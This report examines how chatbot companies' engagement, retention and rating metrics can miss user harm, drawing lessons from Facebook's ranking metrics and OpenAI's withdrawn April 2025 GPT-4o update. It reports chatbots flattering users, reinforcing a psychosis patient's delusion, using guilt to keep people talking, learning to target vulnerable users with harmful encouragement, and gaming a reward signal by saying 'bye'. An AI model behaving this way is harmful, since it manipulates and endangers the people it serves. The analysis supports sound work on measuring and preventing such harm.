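# Choosing product metrics that register user harm in conversational AI

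## How product metrics decide what a chatbot becomes

A product metric is a number that a company tracks regularly to judge how its product is doing and what to change. Companies that run chatbots (conversational programs such as ChatGPT, Claude or Character.AI) rely on these metrics when they choose between two versions of a model or decide whether to release an update. Many are engagement metrics, which measure use, such as time spent, messages sent and daily active users. Retention, a closely related metric, is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. All of these can rise while some users come to harm, and this report examines how a company could choose metrics that register the harm.

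In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to useful things. But people also come back to things they have grown dependent on, and return visits look the same in the data for both.

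### From the headline goal to the launch review

A consumer software firm usually starts with a main goal, ideally a single number. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), an account of experiments at Microsoft, describes this number as one that moves during a short test and still indicates long-term business value and user satisfaction. Managers then break the goal into team targets. At a search engine, for instance, the crawling, ranking and spelling teams may each be responsible for part of the improvement in one quality score.

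Teams try out their ideas in A/B tests, which randomly give users the old or the new version and compare the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain comes from the change. Dmitriev and colleagues report that most Microsoft teams compute hundreds of metrics for each test but use only a handful to decide whether to release. Other metrics are guardrails, which a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, whatever else it improves. On Bing, page load time is usually a guardrail. Almost any new feature slows the page a little, but a large slowdown generally stops the release.

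The results then go to a launch review, which may be a meeting, a written rule or both. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the kind of rule Spotify uses. Suppose a team wants people to play more music. Its success metric is minutes of music, and minutes of podcasts are a guardrail, so that music does not grow at the expense of podcasts. The team also checks whether more users have crashes and whether the two groups are the expected sizes, since a mismatch means the random assignment went wrong.

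Before the test, the team sets a non-inferiority margin for the podcast guardrail, which is the largest fall in podcast minutes that the rule will tolerate. The test starts from the assumption that the true fall is at least as large as the margin, and the guardrail passes only if the data reject that assumption. With a margin of 1 percent, an estimated fall of 0.5 percent passes if its confidence interval extends to a fall of 0.8 percent, but fails if the interval extends to 1.4 percent. Release requires at least one success metric to improve and every guardrail to pass, so an inconclusive guardrail result blocks it.

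A chatbot firm could follow the same procedure with a measure of harm as the guardrail, but a harm that nobody has put on the list cannot stop a launch. Many firms are also less orderly. Schultzberg and colleagues remark that the reasoning behind release decisions is seldom transparent and often varies from team to team.

### How a chatbot differs from a feed

Search engines, shops and social media companies developed most of these methods. A social media feed ranks things that other people have posted, whereas a chatbot company's own model writes every reply. *Friend or Tool?* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) observes that social media companies have long defended themselves as conduits for other people's content, and that a firm that can shape its bot's voice has a weaker claim to that defence. A chatbot company can also adjust far more of its product. An A/B test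 on a feed might change the order of posts, while a test on a chatbot can change how readily it agrees with someone describing a quarrel with their sister.

Chatbot conversations are also private. Anyone who sees a harmful public post can report it, but a harmful chatbot reply normally has only one reader, who may be the person least able to notice that something is wrong.

A user's thumbs-up rates the current chatbot and can also help train the next one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training these models, raters compare candidate replies, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this works well when a rater can judge success on the spot, as with working code, and badly when people bring their relationships and hard decisions to a chatbot. Firms can use ordinary users'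 reactions for training in the same way, at no cost.

Chai Research, a companion-chatbot company, showed early on how strong this loop can be. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) derived labels automatically from user interactions and trained a second model on them to score candidate replies. The app discarded low-scoring replies, so the engagement metric in effect determined which replies users saw. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this increased average conversation length by up to 70 percent and retention by more than 30 percent.

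One result of training on approval is sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. It matters for most of the harms below.

### The harms in view, and the benefits

A single clinical case illustrates three harms to a user's mind and life: emotional reliance, reinforced delusion and the displacement of other relationships. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old under treatment for a first episode of psychosis who spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah. He described it as "the only person that understands me", a sign of emotional reliance, which is dependence on a chatbot for support that crowds out other people, duties or wellbeing. Noah's replies reinforced his delusion by repeatedly endorsing his belief that "all chemicals are poisons",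 and encouraged him to skip doses of his medication. He also spent most evenings alone with the chatbot, and as his use fell during treatment, his attendance at in-person groups rose. This is only one patient, and the psychiatrists note that other causes, such as poor insight into the illness, could have contributed to the failure of his first treatment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) provides broader evidence of displacement, finding that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through reduced human interaction.

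Mishandling a suicidal crisis is the gravest of the harms. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued in California over his suicide. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT affirmed his thoughts of self-harm and that it kept him engaged when he wrote that life was meaningless.

Worse judgement is a milder harm and probably a much more common one. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes someone who asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human answer explained that visitors there should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and expressed regret about the lack of bins. The example comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which found that 11 leading models affirmed users'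 actions 49 percent more often than humans did. In its three experiments, with 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic exchange made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles. Thirty-two were general conceptual pieces with no original data, 36 dealt with dependence, and only seven dealt with psychosis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that there is no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition. It reports that some studies of companion chatbots link heavy use to loneliness and dependence, while others find relief from loneliness or no measurable effect.

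A metric that counted only harms would give its best score to a chatbot that refused to talk to anyone in distress, so a fair metric must also count benefits. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies with 1,301 participants and found that therapy chatbots lowered depression by 0.40 standard deviations, a modest but useful amount, with no significant effect on anxiety. Another analysis, of 18 studies, summarised in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, found a smaller improvement in depression (0.26) but also a modest one in anxiety (0.19). Those trials mostly tested structured programmes over a few weeks, so they provide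 little evidence about months of unsupervised talk with a general assistant. Chatbots are also useful in everyday life. About 70 percent of consumer use of ChatGPT is unrelated to work, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, and the company argues that measures such as GDP miss some of its value.

### Why ordinary metrics miss these harms

Ordinary product metrics miss such harms because the harms are rare and delayed, and because harmed users may like the product or drop out of the data.

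Product metrics can miss a harm when its prevalence, the share of users, views or conversations in which it occurs in a given period, is low. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and academic partners, ran 1.5 million Claude conversations through a classifier, an automatic labeller that marks conversations showing a given sign. It found a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, an A/B test with 100,000 people in each group will have about ten cases in the control group. If the new version doubles the risk, the other group will have about twenty, and the difference falls short of the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Even that comparison requires someone to count the cases, and twenty people barely affect an average taken over the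 whole group.

Averages can mislead even about large groups. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a Bing test of a new ad placement system that seemed to cut the number of ads per page by 0.6 percent. The number had risen on the pages people saw first, and the fall came entirely from pages reloaded with the back button. A chatbot's average could hide differences between groups of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users, only 2 percent of whom would reward harmful encouragement. The models learned to recognise that minority and give them harmful encouragement, while treating everyone else properly. Simulated users are weak evidence of how often this happens in real products, but the experiment shows that a model can behave well on average and still target a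 minority in this way.

Firms' tests can miss harm that develops slowly. *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) gives the standard textbook advice, which is to use metrics that can be measured during the experiment. A typical Bing test lasted a week. Anderson and colleagues cite families who describe weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal and lost sleep, and rarely a single catastrophic reply. A firm can look for slower effects by randomly keeping some users, called a holdout group, on an older version for a long time. This costs money and takes patience, and someone still has to decide what to measure.

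User ratings can miss harm however well they are timed, because harmed users are often satisfied. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up than the baseline. They measured potential for harm, mostly without seeing what users did next, and only some users leave ratings. Randomised evidence from the preprint of the sycophancy study, posted under the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), points the same way. People who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model came away surer that they were right, rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, and were more willing to return. Recognising flattery may not protect users from it. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) felt the chatbot would say they were right whatever they said, and participants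 who recognised the flattery still felt drawn to it.

Message counts have a related weakness, because an angry reply adds as much to the total as a happy one. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined the replies companion apps give when a user tries to say goodbye, such as "I exist solely for you", and tested whether curiosity, guilt, anger or enjoyment kept people typing.

Finally, people drop out of the data. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed the flattery and stopped using AI for emotional matters. Their later ratings, if they leave any, are about other tasks, such as spreadsheets. The young man who talked to Noah deleted his chat history and cut back his use as part of his safety plan, and in a retention chart he would look like any user who got bored. A user who dies or goes into hospital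 also appears only as inactive. Sometimes the firm's own filters remove people. On Microsoft's MSN home page, a filter meant to exclude bots removed real people because a new feature had made them unusually active, so a large rise in engagement looked like a fall. A similar filter on a chatbot could exclude the people who talk to it all night.

### Goodhart's law

Metrics are nearly always proxies, chosen because they are easier to measure than what one cares about. Proxies tend to become less reliable when people use them as targets. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had picked measures of the money supply that tracked inflation well, but the relationship then broke down, most severely for the measures they had chosen as targets. "Any observed statistical regularity", Goodhart said, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed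 upon it for control purposes". Goodhart describes this as a humorous throwaway line in an account reposted online as *Goodhart’s law* (2018). Most people quote Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1 percent of replies got a heart, but the team chose hearts as a signal of satisfaction partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. The team trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward. In a live A/B test, the most heavily trained version received 28 percent more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. Users often give a heart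 as they sign off, so replies containing "bye" had received twice the usual number of hearts. In the trained version, the share of replies containing that word rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and some of those replies came in conversations that nobody was trying to end.

That failure was harmless and easy to spot, unlike Facebook's 2018 change to its feed ranking and the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

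### Four questions for any measure

Measures of harm are also proxies, and Goodhart's law applies to them just as much. Four questions help evaluate any such measure, whether it comes from usage logs, a survey, an experiment or a classifier.

1. What does it count? A thumbs-up rate counts approvals of a reply, which is some distance from whether the reply did the person any good. Likewise, as the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit organisation, points out, sycophancy in a model is a proxy for harm and not the harm itself.

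2. Over what denominator? Suppose 1,000 users have ten conversations each and a classifier flags ten of the 10,000. That is one conversation in 1,000. If all ten belong to one person it is also one user in 1,000, but if they belong to ten people it is one user in 100.

3. What would it miss? The candidates include people who never give feedback, harms that surface after the test ends, and anyone who has left.

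4. Who could distort it? A team can choose a flattering definition, users can rate maliciously, and a model in training can drift towards whatever raises the score. Goodhart added the authorities who set the target, since they want to be able to claim success and may look away when someone games the number.

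## What engagement metrics showed and hid on social media

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed the goal he gave product managers for the News Feed, the scroll of posts people see when they open the app, from showing people relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. The company named its metric for this "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg presented the new goal as healthier, citing research that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for wellbeing than contact with other people. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that the feed would favour posts that spark conversations.

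Facebook also had a business reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site, according to internal documents described in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). One data scientist later wrote that the teams studying the decline "never really figured out why metrics declined".

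### How the points worked

Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric was a points total. CNN Business, citing an internal note, reported the weights for the first half of 2018. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or symbols. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Ten significant comments from strangers came to 90 points, the same as 90 likes with no reduction for closeness.

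To raise this total, the ranking algorithm predicted what each user would do with each post. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review by academics and platform staff, describes the core of such algorithms as a weighted sum of predictions, often with hundreds of further terms. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a cousin's holiday photo and a 2 percent chance of writing a substantial comment under a political quarrel. With a weight of 1 for the like and 30 for the comment, and leaving closeness aside, the photo scores 0.1 and the quarrel 0.6, so the quarrel ranks higher even though the user is five times as likely to respond to the photo. Another term, "downstream MSI", raised the rank of posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares.

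### What the points rewarded

The change worked by some of Facebook's own measures. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. But its public purpose was to improve wellbeing, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general wellbeing between the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. On satisfaction, one holdout test found a 0.5 percent increase in the number of people giving the highest rating, while repeated surveys that summer found many users who thought their feeds had got worse. Both findings can be true, because a count of top ratings leaves out everyone who gave a lower one.

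Publishers noticed which posts the metric rewarded. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that autumn that a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while articles on animals and self-care struggled. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook traffic and had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's own data scientists pursued the concern. They wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and found misinformation and violent content unusually common among reshares. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 percent. Goodhart's law operated here through people outside Facebook, who changed what they posted to suit the metric.

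Staff proposed several fixes. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts, after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then suggested extending the change. She reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In effect, MSI had become a guardrail metric, so a fix to MSI could be rejected for lowering it.

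Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. This reply answers the charge that the ranking change divided society, but not the narrower finding about which posts the change rewarded. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to track such problems. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

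### The angry reaction

Facebook's treatment of the angry emoji shows that a badly chosen weight can last a long time. From 2017 the ranking algorithm counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji took more effort and signalled a stronger response. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post report on internal documents, note that Zuckerberg had once encouraged people to use the angry face on things they disliked, although doing so made Facebook show them more of the same.

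In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to four times that of a like. The next year, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. Staff proposed reducing the weight of anger twice that year, but the company kept the weights both times. In 2020, it cut all reactions to 1.5 likes, and that September it set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change.

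The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that a rarer reaction is a stronger sign of interest than a like, and that "love", which people used about 25 times as often as anger, did far more to promote posts. Both points are fair about the total effect of the emoji weights, but anger clustered on the worst posts, so a modest number of clicks could do damage that didn't show up in the total.

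The scoring had other faults. Until 2020 a comment of a single full stop could count as much as 15 likes. When Facebook judged a post harmful, it could halve the post's score, but scores had no upper limit. Most posts scored a few hundred points and a few scored as high as a billion, so a post with an enormous score stayed at the top of the feed even after Facebook halved its score.

### Time-spent targets

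Meta says that years ago it stopped giving teams goals for the time users spend on its platforms. Lee (2026) reported in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* on Zuckerberg's deposition for a New Mexico case. In it, he agreed that the company had once set goals for teenagers' time on its platform, and said it had focused on other metrics since some point in 2017. He had also told Congress that Instagram's team had no goals for increasing time.

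A trial in Los Angeles in February 2026 tested that account. The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to social media as a child, and Fortune (2026) reports that Meta and Google were found liable. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed Zuckerberg a 2022 document of "milestones" that projected average daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. In another document, KQ2 reported, Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, wrote of a personal "stretch goal" to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg called time a "proxy" for whether people find the product valuable, according to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). In KQ2's account, he also described it as a way to measure Instagram against competitors. A team may find it hard to tell a projection from a target once senior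 managers track the projection and hope to beat a rival on it.

Measuring retention also led Meta to pay attention to children. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) describes an email, more than ten years old, about internal goals to increase the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg said he did not remember the email's context. The Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech’s “Top Priority”* (2026) lists a 2018 Meta report titled "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones are the Best Ones and Other Learnings". The group is a campaign organization and picked the most damaging lines it could find, but the title is consistent with the metric. If young users stay longest, a team trying to increase retention will look for young users, whatever their reasons for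 staying.

YouTube set a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, defended the goal in court by saying that it was meant to give viewers value and that YouTube would regard relentless scrolling as a failure, Channels TV (2026) reported. YouTube's staff did study harm to wellbeing, and one of the unsealed slide decks lists late-night use, heavy habitual use and unintentional use among its main sources. At least the first two should be visible in ordinary usage logs. Yet comments on a 2021 deck about YouTube's wellbeing tools include "How are we measuring wellbeing? Current answer – we're not?" A TikTok document from the same year described compulsive use as "rampant".

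Some Meta employees linked their own metrics to addictive use. One wrote that some users were clearly addicted and worried that "driving sessions", meaning getting people to open the app more often, encouraged the company to make it more addictive. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes this message in a case brought by 29 states. The judge held that the evidence was strong enough for a trial but did not decide whether the platforms are addictive, which Meta disputes. Employees' messages are opinions, and the states' lawyers chose which ones to present. Still, Zuckerberg agreed under oath that Meta knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

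### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Company documents can only show what the company chose to measure. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested engagement ranking from outside the company in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, judging how angry, sad, anxious or happy each author was, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

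The tweets the algorithm chose expressed much more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings typically vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24. Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18.

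Twitter had kept a holdout group on a chronological feed since 2016, and Cunningham and colleagues report that its members saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day than users with the algorithmic feed. The algorithm clearly increased use, but people who rated the tweets one by one barely preferred its choices and liked its political ones less. A company that looked only at usage data would have missed this difference.

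The audit took a snapshot of each feed rather than following users over time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They rated twenty tweets in a survey, which is unlike scrolling past them. The audit measured preferences and momentary feelings, not lasting harm. Separate experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on how people felt about the other political side.

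Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the tweets that people said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

### Attempts to repair the metric

Platforms had been trying to put such answers into their rankings for years. In 2012, YouTube moved from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. It reported fewer clicks at first but higher retention in the long run. It later added satisfaction surveys, which ask a small sample of viewers what they thought of a video. Because few people answer, YouTube trained a model to predict everyone else's answers and uses the predictions in ranking. Facebook did the same with a question about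 whether a post was "worth your time". In a 15-day test in 2020, adding the predicted answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12 percent.

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for roughly 4 percent of the variation. The wording of the survey also matters. Most people give a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is a low bar, so it barely separates the good from the very good. YouTube tried to spread the answers out by offering choices up to "absolutely outstanding".

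Several platforms told the reviewers that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others did not. The reviewers knew of no clear public evidence on this, so outsiders cannot tell whether YouTube's satisfaction surveys or Facebook's "worth your time" questions kept people coming back.

The evidence is better for quality scores, which rate a post independently of who is looking at it. Facebook removed many of these scores from the feeds of a random group of users, mainly those that guarded against clickbait and pages full of adverts. After a month, these users were more active by most metrics and viewed about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube instead demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of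 the holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues say launch tests usually last one or two weeks, which would have favoured the worse feed in both cases.

But retention still measures only use, and a signal that raises it need not make anyone better off. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as general wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, too little for most experiments to detect. Answers to survey questions about particular experiences, such as bullying, change more readily. Averages can also mislead because, as the reviewers point out, a 1 percent change across all users may be a 10 percent change for a tenth of them.

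### Does engagement track value?

At the Los Angeles trial, Zuckerberg defended the companies by saying that "if something is valuable, then people will do it more". Results from 2020 partly support him. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users mostly chronological feeds for three months, those users spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram, while the others stayed longer by choice. But the share of views that went to untrustworthy content also rose in the chronological feeds, by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. The ranked feeds used quality filters as well as engagement predictions, so these results do not show that ranking by engagement alone works well, but they do show that removing the algorithm does not solve the problem of untrustworthy content.

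However, the defence depends on the reverse claim, that if people do something more, it must be valuable to them. Lanier asked whether doing something more could also reflect addiction. Zuckerberg replied that it could, but that he did not think it did in this case. In 2018 he described a counterexample to the reverse claim, writing that people engage more with posts as the posts get closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they did not like them.

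A better defence relies on long-run retention. If harmed users eventually leave, a patient company will lose money by harming them. A 2023 Instagram presentation quoted in the court's order supports this, describing problematic use as a driver of "churn", the loss of users. Teenagers who said that social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to have deleted Instagram. Meta also argues that it has little to gain from excessive use. According to MLex (2026), a Meta executive named Lyons testified that adverts become less valuable the longer a person stays, and that many teen account features reduce time spent.

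This gives a company a reason to care about harm, but does not make retention a good measure of it. Someone who deletes an app because it was interfering with their life shows up in the data only after the app has interfered. Others with the same problem keep using it and count as successes. In the same presentation, 56 percent of the teenagers surveyed said they found it hard to manage their time on social media, far too many for the company to treat continued use as proof that users were content. Engagement measures how well a product holds people's attention, and on feeds it has some connection with what they want, but a company has to measure something else to find out whether the product is good for them.

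### From feeds to chatbots

Much of what happened with MSI depended on an audience. Publishers and political parties wrote for strangers, and reshares carried the angriest posts far beyond the people who chose to follow them. A private chatbot conversation has no reshares and no publishers seeking comments, but training can adapt content to an engagement metric faster than publishers did. BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", whereas a company that trains a model on engagement changes the replies directly, as Chai Research did when it filtered them through a score learned from user behaviour.

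Chatbot metrics can be as ambiguous as clicks. Meta's chatbot, for example, learned to say "bye" because it earned hearts. Even clickbait's negative effects on Facebook took more than a month to appear, so a two-week test is unlikely to reveal whether someone is coming to depend on a chatbot. A company could also repeat the mistake made with Stepanov's proposal by requiring every fix for emotional reliance to leave daily use undiminished, even though reducing reliance will sometimes mean that people talk to the chatbot less.

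Outsiders will find chatbots harder to audit than social media feeds. Milli and colleagues could compare the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected with the most recent tweets from accounts that users followed. Chatbots have no equivalent chronological baseline. Researchers can compare a chatbot with an older or rival model, but those models may share its faults.

The lesson about surveys transfers least well to conversational AI. Surveys exposed a problem on Twitter because users disliked some of what held their attention. But people tend to like sycophancy, as participants did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so they would probably have given a flattering chatbot a high score on a "worth your time" question.

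## Usage, ratings and A/B tests in chatbots

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. All users had it by the next day, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. The new version had done well in A/B tests, but it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, gives the fullest account of how this happened.

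### How the update passed its checks

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the resulting model. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with changes to memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

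OpenAI then checked the combined model in four ways. In offline evaluations, it ran the model on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, focused on what a malicious user might do with the model but also covered questions about suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use.

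OpenAI's model had good offline results, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and the company had researchers working on emotional reliance. Managers therefore had only a few testers' unease to weigh against the favourable results, and they decided to launch, which OpenAI has since called "the wrong call".

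An A/B test with more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, because ratings, preferences and usage all measure approval or use, and flattery can raise all of them.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, try some models on volunteers first and announce even subtle updates. It also committed to blocking launches when proxy measures or testers indicate behaviour problems, even if A/B results look good. That last promise matters most, because in April the testers were uneasy but had no measurements to set against the favourable A/B results.

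OpenAI also admitted that it had not been focusing on people who use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. This use had been less common a year earlier, and OpenAI's tests had not kept up with the change.

### The version called HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that engineers had built many candidate versions of the April update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, which the company then A/B tested. According to four employees, users preferred the replies from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

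Return visits therefore helped decide which candidate model was chosen. If candidates differ in both usefulness and flattery, and both qualities bring people back, choosing the one with the highest return rate selects partly for flattery. Goodhart's law applies here even if nobody trains a model directly on return visits.

The two accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If the employees are right, OpenAI's problem was more a lack of measurement than a failure to notice the flattery. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

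OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included GG, but the company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. GG was presumably also the baseline in HH's A/B test. An A/B test measures only the difference between two versions, so each update in a series can add a little flattery and still look acceptable beside the one before. Comparison with a holdout group kept on a much older version would show the total increase.

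OpenAI also relied on signals of user approval other than thumbs ratings. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that the company had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these choices did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they were popular, and engineers kept using the method in later updates. They did so despite warnings from some colleagues that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

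### What a return visit can show

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it put task completion ahead of time spent, and that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It also said it was getting better at measuring long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment.

Dropping time spent as a goal is an improvement, because someone who gets their lab results explained in two minutes and then closes the app should count as a success. But OpenAI did not explain how it measures whether people did what they came for, which is hard to tell from a log. Even an accurate measure of this could miss harm, since a person who came to have their suspicions about a neighbour confirmed may leave with what they wanted. The other measures in the statement, daily, weekly and monthly return, are easy to count.

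A chatbot's return rate can fall when the product helps users more and rise when it harms them. Suppose two people each open a chatbot every day for a month, so their return rates are identical. One is practising Spanish. The other asks it whether to answer each text message, what to eat and when to go to bed, and panics on reaching the message limit. If an update teaches the first person so well that they need only two sessions a week, their return rate falls. An update that leads more people to behave like the second person will raise the average.

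The second person is hypothetical but closely resembles real users. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues classed as showing severe dependence, users asked things like "should I shower or eat first", and some kept coming back after saying they meant to act on their own. Surveying users about trust might not distinguish the two people either. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, even though its replies were less likely to mention the other person in the user's conflict.

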